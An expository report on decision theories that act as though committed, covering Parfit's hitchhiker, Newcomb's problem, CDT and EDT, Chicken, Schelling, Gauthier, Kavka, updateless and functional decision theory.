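# Decision Theories That Act as Though They Had Made Commitments: Their Gains and Costs in Threats and Bargaining

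## Commitment, prediction and the two standard decision theories

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Under the usual rules, an agent always takes the act that it now expects to have the best results. Under a smaller family of rules, it does what it would earlier have committed itself to do, even though it never made that commitment and the act no longer benefits it. It may keep a promise when it has nothing more to gain, or carry out a threat that hurts it. This can benefit the agent when others foresee how it will behave and respond accordingly. It can also leave the agent much worse off, for instance when the other side has made a commitment of its own.

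The best-known test case is Parfit's hitchhiker. A traveller is dying in a desert. A driver offers her a lift to town for 1,000, which she would have to withdraw from a cash machine when they arrive. Nobody can make her pay once she is there, but the driver predicts perfectly whether she will, and takes her only if she will. She values survival at 1,000,000 in the same units.

Parfit (1984) told the original story about himself in *Reasons and Persons*. His version has no figures, and nobody dies in it. His car breaks down at midnight, and the only other driver can tell that he is lying because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. Parfit used the story to argue against the view that it is irrational to do what one believes will be worse for oneself. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) used the case to argue against the two standard theories of choice,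 with the figures above and a driver who is right 99% of the time.

Suppose the traveller has reached town. She is alive whatever she does next, so paying leaves her with 999,000 and refusing leaves her with 1,000,000. If she always takes the better option available to her, she refuses. The driver foresees this and does not take her to town.

| What she does on arrival | Worth, judged in the desert | Worth, judged in town |
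|---|---|---|
| Pay | 999,000 | 999,000 |
| Refuse | 0 | 1,000,000 |

Parfit argued that the traveller could not simply decide, back in the desert, to pay. Nobody can decide to do what they know they will not do, and she knows she will not pay because she knows she never acts against her own interest.

A binding contract would save her. If she could sign one in the desert, with a penalty of more than 1,000 for failing to pay, paying would be the better act in town, and the driver would predict that she would pay. She would be better off even if the contract cost her 900,000 to draw up.

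### Expected utility and the two theories

Both standard theories start from expected utility. In the definition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, an act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act:

EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o), summed over the outcomes o.

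The probabilities change as the agent learns things. Its prior is the set of probabilities it holds before the observations of the problem arrive. When it observes x, the usual rule replaces the prior probability of any state s with the probability of s given x:

P(s | x) = P(s and x) / P(x).

What remains open is how to read the word "if" in the first formula, and the two theories read it differently. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news, given everything now known. A follower of EDT treats her own act as one more piece of evidence and picks the act with the highest value of

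Σ P(o | x, a) × U(o).

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility, given everything now known. A follower of CDT picks the act with the highest value of

Σ P(o | x, do(a)) × U(o).

The notation do(a) comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It means setting the act to a and changing only what that act would cause. Philosophers have formulated CDT in several other ways, but the versions agree on the cases that matter here.

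The two theories recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box that holds 1,000 and an opaque box that holds either 1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone, or both. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take it alone, and has left it empty if he expected her to take both. A follower of EDT reasons that if she takes one box, the million is 99% likely to be there. One box therefore has an expected value of 990,000, and two boxes have 11,000. A follower of CDT reasons that nothing she does now can change whether the million is there. If p is the probability that the opaque box is full, one box is worth p × 1,000,000, and two boxes are worth 1,000 more whatever p is. So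 she takes both, and usually gets only 1,000.

A follower of EDT refuses to pay the driver, even though people who pay are the ones who get rescued. By the time she chooses, she already knows that she is in town, so her act gives her no further evidence about whether the driver picked her up. It is evidence only about whether she is 1,000 poorer. (Strictly, the calculation needs some chance that the driver errs, because a driver who never errs makes "in town and refusing" impossible, and a probability conditional on an impossible event is undefined. However small that chance is, she refuses.) Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, which they note has exactly the same structure as the hitchhiker problem. A follower of EDT who can see the million takes both boxes, just as a follower of CDT does.

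In the desert things look different to both agents, and the notion of a policy makes it clear why. A policy is a full plan that says what the agent does after each thing it might observe. It can be written as a function π, where

π(x) = a

means that the agent does a after observing x. One can judge a policy ex ante, that is, from the prior, before any of the observations come in. Judged that way, "pay on arrival" is worth 999,000 and "refuse on arrival" is worth nothing. A follower of CDT in the desert would sign the contract because signing causes the driver to expect payment. A follower of EDT would sign because having signed is good news about the driver. Timing explains the rest: the contract comes before the driver's decision and the cash machine comes after it. A follower of CDT would likewise bind herself to take one box in Newcomb's problem, as Yudkowsky and Soares note, provided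 that the offer reached her before the predictor made his prediction.

### Threats, backward induction and Chicken

The driver also has a choice to make, so the hitchhiker problem is a small game, a situation in which each player's result depends on what the others choose. A strategy in game theory is the same thing as a policy. A player's best response is the strategy that does best for that player against given strategies of the others. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

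Much of the argument about threats and commitments uses the game of Chicken. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each may yield by swerving or dare by driving on. Each wants the other to yield, and both do worst if neither does. *Open-minded updatelessness*, an essay by Macé, Clifton and Kollin on agents who stick to a plan while their view of the situation grows, assigns −10 to a crash, −1 to yielding to a driver who dares, and 0 to daring against one who yields. It says only that the loss when both yield is between 0 and 1. This report uses the midpoint, a payoff of −0.5, which gives the following game, and keeps the same numbers for every later game of Chicken.

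| Ann's payoff, Ben's payoff | Ben yields | Ben dares |
|---|---|---|
| Ann yields | −0.5, −0.5 | −1, 0 |
| Ann dares | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

If Ann and Ben choose at the same moment, each does best to dare if the other yields and to yield if the other dares. This gives two equilibria in which one yields and the other dares, and the payoffs don't determine which one occurs. In a third equilibrium, each dares with probability 1/19, for an expected payoff of about −0.53 each.

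Now suppose that Ben moves first, Ann sees his move, and she has announced that she will dare whatever he does. Her announcement can be tested by backward induction, which *Game Theory* (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003) describes as starting with the last moves of the game, finding the player's best move in each case, taking those moves as given, and then stepping back to the moves before them. Ann moves last. If Ben has yielded, her best move is to dare, which gives her 0 rather than −0.5. If he has dared, her best move is to yield, which gives her −1 rather than −10. Ben can work this out, so he dares, and Ann ends up with −1.

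Her announcement was not a credible threat. A threat is credible if the player who makes it would want to carry it out when the time came, and Ann would not. Even so, "Ben yields, and Ann dares whatever he does" is a Nash equilibrium. If Ben believes her, he yields, so she never has to carry out the threat and loses nothing by her strategy. Backward induction rules out this equilibrium because it also requires Ann's choice to be the best one for her if Ben does not yield. The traveller's promise in the hitchhiker case fails the same test. She moves last and would refuse to pay, so the driver, foreseeing this, goes on without her.

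### Gaining by giving up an option

If Ann pulls off her steering wheel before Ben moves and throws it out of the window where he can see it, she can no longer yield. Ben now gets −1 if he yields and −10 if he doesn't, so he yields. Ann gets 0 instead of −1 by destroying one of her own options. An extra option does no harm to someone deciding alone, since she can leave it unused, but having the option to back down can leave her worse off against someone who anticipates what she will do.

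Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, built a theory of bargaining on this point. He wrote that freedom "may be freedom to capitulate". In his example, a buyer would pay up to 20,000 for a house but wants it for 16,000, and the seller knows both facts. Saying "16,000 and no more" achieves little. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits 5,000 if he pays more than 16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over 21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. Once the buyer shows him the bet, the seller can only accept 16,000 or keep the house.

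Schelling applied the same reasoning to threats that the threatener would have no reason to carry out, such as calling a costly strike over a few cents an hour. The threatener never gains from the strike itself, but he has a reason to bind himself to it if he thinks the threat will work. He must do so in a way that leaves the other side with the last chance to avoid disaster. Schelling's example is a driver who speeds up until he cannot stop, in full view of the other driver. By his later account, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he had the idea in graduate school while reading reviews, not the book itself, of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the founding work of game theory.

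At almost the same time another economist, Strotz (1955), arrived at self-binding from a problem with only one person in it. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* opens with the lines of the *Odyssey* in which the hero asks his crew to tie him up and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Its subject is a consumer who plans her spending over many years and gives extra weight to the near future. As the dates draw nearer the weights shift, and she abandons the plan although nothing unforeseen has happened. Strotz described two remedies. She can "precommit" by closing off later options or by arranging a penalty for her future self, as people do when they join a savings scheme with a poor rate of return. Or she can plan consistently, by choosing the best plan among those that she will actually follow. Consistent planning does not help the hitchhiker, because the only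 plan that she will follow leaves her in the desert. Her problem also has a different source. Strotz's consumer changes her mind about what matters, but the hitchhiker values life and money in town just as she did before, and refuses to pay only because the driver has already done his part.

The bet and the missing steering wheel are commitment devices, which are things outside the agent's reasoning that remove or penalize later options. Parfit gave another example, in which an armed robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe, and the man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane so that threats can't influence him. Such devices work for a follower of CDT or EDT because they change what she can do later, or what is in her interest to do. But she has to foresee the problem and have a device available, and the other side has to see her use it. The commitment can also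 be reversed. Schelling observed that the seller of the house might offer the third party a modest sum to call off the bet. Strotz thought that people would precommit far more often if they were surer of their future tastes and opportunities.

An agent who decides in another way can get the same benefit. Suppose the traveller is someone who pays in town because "pay on arrival" was the best policy when she was in the desert. She needs no contract. The driver correctly predicts that she will pay and takes her, and at the cash machine she hands over 1,000 though nothing stops her from walking off. Likewise, if Ann's policy is to dare whatever Ben does and Ben can predict this, she gets her 0 without removing the steering wheel. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to precommit to something, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had precommitted to it.

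An agent can do without a contract only under two conditions. The other side must be able to tell what the agent's policy is. The agent must also carry it out when the time comes, even though the act is then a mistake according to both CDT and EDT. Some causal decision theorists endorse adopting such a policy but not acting on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, in Newcomb's problem, one can hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box and still irrational to take only one. Parfit similarly said that the man with the drug was rational to swallow it and acted irrationally afterwards. Anyone who thinks that the traveller makes no mistake by paying at the cash machine has to explain what reason she has to pay once she is safe.

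## Following a plan after it has stopped paying: resolute choice and constrained maximization

Philosophers who think the traveller should pay have mostly looked for her reason in the plan that includes the payment. Her best plan in the desert was to get a lift and then pay for it. Whether that gives her a reason to finish the plan depends on how an agent should treat her own plans, and there are three standard answers to that question.

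### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

Suppose that a student has an exam in the morning and an invitation to a party tonight. In the afternoon she values the possible evenings like this:

- Stay at home: 5
- Go to the party, and at ten o'clock
  - leave: 10
  - stay late: 0

By ten, however, she will want to stay late. A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best now and doesn't ask whether she will follow it. She goes to the party meaning to leave at ten, but changes her mind and gets 0. A sophisticated chooser predicts what her later self will prefer and makes only plans that self will follow, which Strotz called consistent planning. She sees that she would not leave at ten, so her real options are 5 and 0, and she stays at home. A resolute chooser goes to the party and gets 10, because she leaves at ten as planned even though she would by then prefer to stay.

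These values all reflect what the student wants in the afternoon, and one could ask why that should count for more than what the student wants at ten. The hitchhiker case avoids that difficulty because the traveller's values never change. Without a contract, a naive traveller and a sophisticated one both stay in the desert, the first because the driver foresees that she will change her mind and the second because she foresees it herself. A resolute traveller ends up with 999,000.

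The term "resolute choice" comes from the philosopher Edward McClennen and can be understood in two ways. On one reading, resoluteness is an inner power to bind oneself. At ten o'clock the student wants to stay, but she leaves anyway. *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* (Andreou, 2022) defines it in roughly this way, as a willingness to stick to a plan even when one believes it conflicts with one's present preferences.

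On the other reading there is no such conflict. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, wrote that a resolute agent never acts against her preferences, at the time of choice, among the acts available to her. Those preferences depend on the plan she is following. She prefers to leave at ten as the final step of this evening's plan, even though she would prefer staying if she compared the two outcomes on their own. McClennen knew that psychologists had documented seemingly irrational preferences that shift with context. He suggested that such preferences are sometimes useful, and therefore rational.

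Defenders of the inner-power reading must explain why acting against one's own preference is not simply a mistake. Defenders of McClennen's own reading must explain why the traveller should still have a plan-sensitive preference at the cash machine, when that preference can no longer benefit her. Bermudez (2010) raised a related worry in *Pitfalls for realistic decision theory*, arguing that resolute choice looks compelling from one perspective but the agent has to act from another.

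### Constrained maximization

The philosopher David Gauthier reached a similar position from moral theory. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he tried to show that rational, self-interested people would accept certain moral principles as rules for dealing with one another. The obstacle was the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. In Andreou's version, two bank robbers each face two years for illegal possession of a firearm, plus another ten for armed robbery if the other gives evidence. Each can take a year off his own sentence by giving evidence.

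| Years in prison: A, B | B stays silent | B gives evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | 2, 2 | 12, 1 |
| A gives evidence | 1, 12 | 11, 11 |

A straightforward maximizer always takes the act with the best expected consequences, so he gives evidence. A constrained maximizer cooperates with those he expects to cooperate and defects against everyone else. If the robbers can read each other's dispositions, two constrained maximizers serve two years each, and both robbers in any pair that includes a straightforward maximizer serve eleven. If they read each other imperfectly, constraint is better only when they do so accurately enough. A constrained maximizer always passes up the one-year sentence he could get by giving evidence against a cooperating partner. As McClennen put it, he benefits from his disposition in his opportunities to choose rather than in the choices he makes.

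Constrained maximization is more than long-term self-interest. If the same two people play many rounds, a straightforward maximizer may also cooperate for a while, to keep the other side cooperating. But McClennen noted that on the last round of a series of known length, a constrained maximizer still cooperates with another constrained maximizer, while a straightforward maximizer does not. The last round resembles the cash machine case because nothing that happens later can reward the agent for cooperating.

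### Intentions that it would be irrational to carry out

If a disposition to keep promises can pay, so can a disposition to carry out threats, and here the results are harder to accept. Kavka (1987), in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, considered a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because spies would probably discover a bluff. Retaliation after an attack would kill millions of innocent people and protect nobody. Kavka drew three paradoxical conclusions about such cases:

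- It can be right to form an intention to do something that it would be wrong to do.
- A rational and morally good agent cannot form this intention, although a vengeful one can.
- It can therefore be right for a good agent to try to corrupt herself.

These are moral paradoxes, and they don't always carry over to rationality. Leaders who have lost their country and care nothing for foreigners would do wrong by retaliating, but they might not act irrationally. Kavka therefore stipulated an agent with no interest in revenge who knows that the reasons against retaliating will outweigh the reasons for it. For her, three plausible statements clash:

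1. It would be irrational to retaliate after an attack.
2. It is rational to form the intention to retaliate, because nothing else will reliably prevent the attack.
3. If it would be irrational to do something, it is irrational to form the intention to do it.

At least one of these claims must be false. Gauthier rejected the first in a 1984 article, *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality*. Kavka rejected the third, so he had to explain how a rational agent gets the intention she needs. She can't simply decide to have it, because she sees that she will have better reason to hold back. She has to make herself less rational in the right respect, through some process that changes her beliefs or values. Parfit called this "rational irrationality", and his man with the drug is an example.

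Gauthier argued in his article that if retaliation were irrational, rational agents couldn't form the intention they ought to have. Kavka answered that they could, by giving up some of their rationality. To the objection that the same agent would then be both rational and irrational, he replied that she would be rational at one time and irrational later. Gauthier also held that a rational agent assesses whole plans rather than single acts. Kavka agreed that plans save effort and make cooperation easier, but he thought that a rational person drops a plan when much is at stake and she has learned something important, such as that deterrence has failed.

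Gauthier's remaining argument was that retaliators would do better on average. Kavka imagined an eccentric billionaire who gives fortunes to everyone with some plainly irrational trait. Acquiring the trait could be rational, but the money would not make the trait or the acts that result from it rational.

Kavka thought that another case, his toxin puzzle, settled the matter. Someone offers you a million dollars, payable tomorrow morning, if at midnight tonight you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The people making the offer can tell what you intend, and the payment doesn't depend on whether you drink. By the afternoon you either have the money or you don't, so drinking would only make you ill. Kavka concluded that it is rational to form the intention, if you can, and irrational to drink. The puzzle involves no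 enemy or threat, so his case against statement 3 does not depend on the horror of nuclear war.

### Gauthier's change of mind

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, still says that you should drink. He imagines that you could convince the donor by spending the night strapped to a couch, with a timer set to release the toxin into your mouth in the morning. Most people would accept that for a million dollars. He argues that it would surely be better to decide to drink and get a night's sleep.

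The disagreement with Kavka and Parfit is about what makes an act rational. They treat the rationality of an act as people commonly treat the truth of a belief. A belief is true or false however someone reached it, even though people are occasionally better off with a false one. Similarly, an act is either the best one available at the time or it isn't, even though people are occasionally better off with a disposition to do something else. Gauthier denies that acts can be judged independently in this way. For him, an act is rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it, and a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go best, counting both the acts it makes possible and the acts it leads to. For example, someone who can sincerely offer to return a favour receives favours that others miss. But Gauthier has no obvious way to deny that the billionaire's trait would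 be rational if it were itself a way of deliberating.

He also kept statement 3, in the form that nobody can rationally intend to do something she expects will be irrational to do. But he gave up the premise that linked the intention to the act. In 1984 that premise was roughly that if it was rational to form the intention, and the circumstances are the ones the agent foresaw, it is rational to carry it out. This applies to both kept promises and failed threats.

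By 1994 he had noticed a problem with the words "the circumstances are the ones the agent foresaw". A person who makes a threat may foresee what will happen if it fails, but when it does fail, she still learns that making it was not to her advantage. If she carries it out anyway, she ignores this. An agent who has to keep a promise after receiving the benefit learns no such thing, because her promise got her what she wanted.

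He therefore replaced the old premise with a new test. It is rational to carry out a commitment only if, at that time, the agent expects to do better by carrying it out than she would have done had she made no commitment at all. Two examples led him to this comparison. Someone who rashly promises to meet a friend, forgetting that she needs the time to prepare for an important interview, would have done better to promise nothing, so she may break the promise. Someone who offers 100 dollars for an object that the owner would have sold for 50 has also made a mistake, but if the object is worth 100 to her, she is still better off than if she had made no offer, and she should pay. If buyers felt free to back out whenever they discovered that a lower offer would have been accepted, nobody would sell to them.

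The hitchhiker problem and the game of Chicken show how the test separates promises from threats. In the version of Chicken where Ben moves first, Ann threatens to dare no matter what he does. Without the threat, he dares and she yields.

| | The traveller's promise to pay | Ann's threat to dare |
|---|---|---|
| Result with no commitment | 0 | −1 |
| Result if the commitment works | 999,000, after paying | 0, with nothing to carry out |
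| Result of carrying it out when the time comes | 999,000 | −10 |
| Result of breaking it at that point | 1,000,000 | −1 |
| Gauthier's 1984 view | Pay | Dare, if the threat was more than 90% likely to work |
| Gauthier's 1994 view | Pay | Yield |

The 90% comes from the first premise. If the threat works with probability q, making it is worth −10 × (1 − q), which is better than −1 only if q is above 0.9. Under the 1994 test this probability makes no difference. Carrying out the threat leaves Ann with −10, whereas never threatening would have left her with −1. She therefore should not carry it out, and because she knows this in advance, she cannot sincerely make the threat. Gauthier points to an underlying difference in structure, which is that an agent has to do the act she would rather avoid when her promise succeeds but not when her threat does.

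He admitted that the result was "personally somewhat embarrassing", since he had defended deterrence more than once. The test also rules out keeping some promises that are worth making. In his example, two farmers can help each other with the harvest, and the second has to decide whether to return the first one's help. If they don't help each other, the second farmer gets 5. If they do, he gets 8 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. Promising help is worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4 to him, so he would like to promise. But if his luck is bad, keeping the promise gives him 0, which is less than 5, so under the new test he shouldn't keep it. He could promise to help only if his luck is good, but the first farmer would then expect 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 from helping and can get 9 by refusing, so they both harvest alone.

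Gauthier's remedy was to let agents adopt general policies. For example, a firm may have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. One round of retaliation may lose it money, even counting the effect on its reputation, but retaliating is still rational if the firm is better off than if it had never had the policy. This readmits some threats, along with risky promises like the farmer's. It still excludes what Gauthier called apocalyptic threats, whose execution would harm the agent more than the whole policy could ever benefit it, and so it excludes nuclear deterrence of the kind Kavka described. Gauthier accepted this limit and concluded that no account of reasons can guarantee that someone who acts on them does best as judged from every point in time.

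### Whether promises and threats can come apart

MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, argues that they cannot. He starts from a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the other player will cooperate with 80% probability if you fully commit yourself to cooperating after him, so you may have to cooperate with someone who has already defected. This commitment looks like a promise but has the structure of a threat, because carrying it out can leave you worse off than if you had never made it. Gauthier's farmer example had already shown this. The distinction he drew in 1994 therefore separates commitments that can leave the agent worse off from those that can't, and it puts some promises in the same group as threats.

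MacIntosh also asks why falling behind should matter so much. The traveller who pays gives up 1,000, and Ann, if she dares after her threat has failed, gives up 9. Both pass up a better option at the last moment, and he thinks the two cases differ only in degree. The traveller is still ahead of where she would have been without her promise. But someone who refuses to make a threat may give up an excellent chance of her best result only to avoid an unlikely disaster. If an agent should normally maximize expected utility, MacIntosh sees no reason for her to stop doing so when the commitment is a threat. Gauthier can reply that the difference is one of kind, because the traveller ends up ahead, with 999,000 instead of 0, while Ann ends up behind, with −10 instead of −1. This reply works only if being ahead of where one would have been is a reason to act even when a better act is available, which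 Kavka and Parfit deny.

His other main objection would undermine both promises and threats. Suppose that the traveller adopts a disposition to pay because having it serves her desires. Once she is in town, she no longer needs that disposition, and a disposition to keep her money would serve her desires better. If the first disposition was rational because it served her desires, she should now switch to the second. The driver can foresee the switch and won't take her. MacIntosh calls this the reversion problem, and he concludes that both of Gauthier's theories end up recommending the same acts as straightforward maximization. Gauthier replied in correspondence that an agent whose commitments lapsed in this way would not have the most advantageous way of deliberating. MacIntosh agreed, but he doubts that any way of deliberating can avoid the problem while the agent's desires stay the same.

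His own solution is for the agent to change her desires. Before making the promise, she should come to care more about keeping promises than about her original goals, and before making the threat, she should come to want retaliation. Carrying out the commitment then serves the desires she has at the time, so on this proposal promises and threats are both rational. The proposal resembles Parfit's drug, except that the agent remains rational throughout. It goes further than McClennen's plan-sensitive preferences, which don't change how she ranks the outcomes. It is also very demanding, because an agent would have to be able to revise her deepest aims whenever that benefited her. If her threat failed, she would then sincerely want the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

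Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, rejected a different assumption, shared by Gauthier and Kavka, that a fully rational agent cannot simply form an intention that she sees would be irrational to carry out. Kroon agrees with Kavka that retaliation would be irrational, but he thinks a rational agent can intend it without first corrupting herself. Imagining the attack makes her angry, and in that imagined situation she chooses revenge. The anger comes from her own attachment to the things under attack, so the choice is not foreign to her. Her opponents know that people are like this, and she makes sure she has the weapons to retaliate. Kroon compares her to a glass, which is still fragile even if it wouldn't break in some highly unusual conditions. An agent can likewise be fully rational even though a great enough shock might make her act irrationally.

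This shows how someone might come to have the intention, but it helps less against a good predictor. Kroon says that if the attack came and the agent were still rational, she would not retaliate. An opponent who could foresee that would have nothing to fear, so her threat deters only as far as there is a real chance that her rationality will give way. Kroon concedes that imagined anger can be a poor guide to what people do. He says this was always a problem for the American promise to avenge a nuclear attack on Western Europe, because the victims would have been allies.

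More recent work has focused on promises and self-control rather than threats. Andreou surveys several arguments that a rational agent can be resolute. According to some, it can be rational not to reopen a question one has settled. In others, like Gauthier's, one first evaluates ways of deliberating and then defends whatever acts the best of them leads to. If such arguments succeed, she suggests, rational agents may not need contracts and penalties, which would only make up for irrational wavering. She also questions the contrast between judging acts and judging ways of deliberating, since one can judge either as a whole or as it unfolds through time. In her view, the two verdicts appear to conflict only when someone judges the act one way and the deliberation the other. Applied to the traveller, this means that someone who praises her policy for the whole journey should judge the payment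 as part of that journey, and someone who judges the payment from the moment she reaches the cash machine should judge her policy from that moment too.

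## How updateless and functional decision theory choose

Updateless decision theory (UDT) judges every choice by the agent's prior, the beliefs she held before observing anything. The traveller at the cash machine works out which policy was best by that prior, and does what that policy prescribes for someone who has reached town. She can do this without any special power to hold herself to a plan or any new desire to keep promises.

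### The two rules

Under the usual, updateful rule, an agent revises her probabilities after each observation and then picks an act. After observing x, she does the act a with the highest value of

Σ P(o if a, given x) × U(o).

Under the updateless rule, she finds the policy π with the highest value of

Σ P(o if π) × U(o),

and after observing x she does π(x).

As before, P is her prior, o runs over the possible outcomes, U(o) is the utility of an outcome, and π(x) is the act that π prescribes after x. "If" can again be read causally or evidentially, so each rule comes in several versions. An updateful agent uses x to change her probabilities, while an updateless agent uses it only to look up the act her policy prescribes.

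An agent who chooses policies by their prior value usually acts as she would if she updated on her observations. Suppose that what she does after one observation affects only what happens after that observation. The prior value of a policy is then a weighted average with one term for each possible observation. She maximizes the average by making each term as high as possible, which is what an updateful agent does. Wei Dai (2009) gives an example in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Someone empties an urn of five red and five white balls one at a time, and before each draw the agent states the probability of red, scoring points for accuracy. The policy with the best average score over all possible orders is to state the share of red balls left in the urn. A Bayesian who updates after every draw gives the same answers.

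The two rules can disagree when what she would do after one observation affects what happens after another, or how likely she is to make the first observation at all. This is common when somebody predicts her choices.

### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009) gives the standard example. A predictor who never lies or errs tosses a fair coin. On tails, he asks the agent for 100. On heads, he gives her 10,000, but only if she would have paid the 100 on tails. She learns of the arrangement only after the coin has landed tails, and she will never meet him again.

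By the prior, the policy of paying is worth

0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = 4,950,

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, however, paying is a sure loss of 100. An updateful agent now gives heads a probability of zero, so the 10,000 drops out of her calculation and she refuses. An updateless agent still gives heads a weight of one half, and pays. The predictor doesn't have to be perfect for this. If he is right with probability q, the paying policy is better by 5,000 × (2q − 1) − 50, which is positive whenever q is above 50.5%.

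*Updateless Decision Theory*, a page on LessWrong, the online forum where both essays appeared, describes CDT and EDT as dynamically inconsistent in this case. Agents who follow either theory refuse when the request comes, although they would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand. With enough warning, they could have committed themselves to agreeing. Nesov mentions a contract under which the agent forfeits 1,000 if she refuses, but in his version she learns of the game too late to sign one.

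Paying is harder to accept in counterfactual mugging than in the hitchhiker problem, because the agent knows she will never get the prize, whereas the traveller has already been rescued. Gauthier's 1994 test would let the agent keep her money, since paying leaves her with −100 and she would have had 0 without a commitment. The updateless rule is closer to his 1984 view. Like that view, it would have Ann dare even after her threat had failed, provided that the threat had been likely enough to work. The rule's most disputed verdicts also come from accepting a known loss. In Bomb, for example, the agent chooses a box that she can see contains a bomb.

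An updateless agent's choice also depends on what else she thought might happen. A comment under Nesov's essay introduces a second predictor, who gives 10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay the first. Suppose the agent will meet exactly one of them, and p is her prior probability of meeting the second. Being disposed to pay is worth 4,950 × (1 − p) and being disposed to refuse is worth 10,000 × p, so she should pay only if p is below about one third. She still chooses by her prior p after she meets the first predictor.

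### The hitchhiker again, and two transparent boxes

Suppose the driver is right 99% of the time. If the traveller's policy is to pay on arrival, he takes her with probability 0.99, and the policy is worth 0.99 × 999,000 = 989,010. If her policy is to refuse, he takes her only by mistake, and the policy is worth 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000. An updateless traveller therefore pays. When she reaches the cash machine, she knows she is safe, but her calculation still includes the possibility of being left in the desert. With these stakes, she would pay even if the driver's guesses were only slightly better than a coin toss.

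Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes has the same structure, except that the agent also has a choice to make if the predictor leaves the second box empty. He puts the million in that box if he predicts that she would take it alone on seeing it full, and he is right 99% of the time. She can see the second box full or empty, and in each case she can take one box or both, so she has four policies to compare.

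| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Value by the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Take both | 990,010 |
| Take one box | Take one box | 990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | 11,000 |
| Take both | Take one box | 10,010 |

An updateless agent follows the policy in the top row. She leaves the 1,000 when she sees the million and takes it when the million is missing. Agents who follow CDT or EDT take both boxes whatever they see, and they nearly always find one of the boxes empty.

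The policy in the bottom row is the reason the predictor has to forecast her response to a full box and not simply what she will do. An agent with that policy takes both boxes exactly when the million is there. If the predictor filled the box whenever he expected her to take only one, she would prove him wrong every time, and he could not be 99% accurate. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, avoid the contradiction by having him predict her response to one particular observation. They note that the philosopher Christopher Meacham avoided it by barring agents from such policies.

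### Wei Dai's theory and Meacham's

Dai arrived at the updateless rule by thinking of the agent as a program. The program S receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sense data, and returns an output. For each possible output Y, S works out what would logically follow if it returned Y when given X. Any program that runs S on X, or runs other code on X that always gives the same results as S, would then receive Y. Dai treated the physical world as one more program with S inside it.

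Dai's version of counterfactual mugging is a few lines of code (with heads and tails swapped). One line runs S if the coin toss leads the predictor to ask for money, and another runs the predictor's forecast of S if it doesn't. If S returns "pay", the results of both lines change. The agent never sets the probability of any world to zero. It can leave a world out of the calculation only because its answer to X makes no difference there.

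Dai did not explain how an agent should work out the logical consequences of its choice. He assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies the probabilities, and called the handling of mathematical uncertainty an open problem. (Being updateless about mathematical facts as well as coin tosses brings difficulties of its own.)

In this first version the agent chose an output only for the input it had received. A later version chooses the whole policy, as in the updateless rule above. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes it as a calculation that the agent can finish before any input arrives. For every mapping f from inputs to outputs, the agent computes

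EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where E is a way that the world might run and M(f, E) is its probability if the agent implements f. It then finds the best mapping f\* and returns f\*(X). The change matters when several copies have to coordinate. Suppose that two copies receive the labels 1 and 2, and both win a prize only if they choose different doors. A copy that considers only its own input has to guess what the other will do. If both compute the best mapping and break ties in the same way, they settle on something like "1 goes left, 2 goes right" without communicating.

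Dai's essay, which did not yet use the name "updateless decision theory", appeared on 13 August 2009, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. That was about five months after Nesov's puzzle. The philosopher Meacham had already reached a similar rule from another direction in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), the draft of which is dated 20 May 2009. The paper replied to a defence of standard decision theory by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. They had described agents who make a disastrous series of choices because they cannot bind themselves, and argued that this does not count against the rule the agents follow. Meacham suggested rejecting that argument.

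Under Meacham's alternative, cohesive decision theory, an agent should do what it would have bound itself to do given its initial probabilities. The theory has an evidential and a causal version. Neither involves treating the agent as a program or working out what follows logically from its output.

### Functional decision theory

An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure everywhere it is run or predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and her predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work and both compute 6288 + 1048, both will show 7336, even though neither causes the other's result and their designs may differ. If both are also pink, that is a coincidence, and replacing one with a green calculator would not change the colour of the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation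 between two systems that compute the same function "subjunctive dependence". When an FDT agent imagines deciding differently, she also imagines changes in everything that depends on her decision in this way, but not in things that are merely correlated with it.

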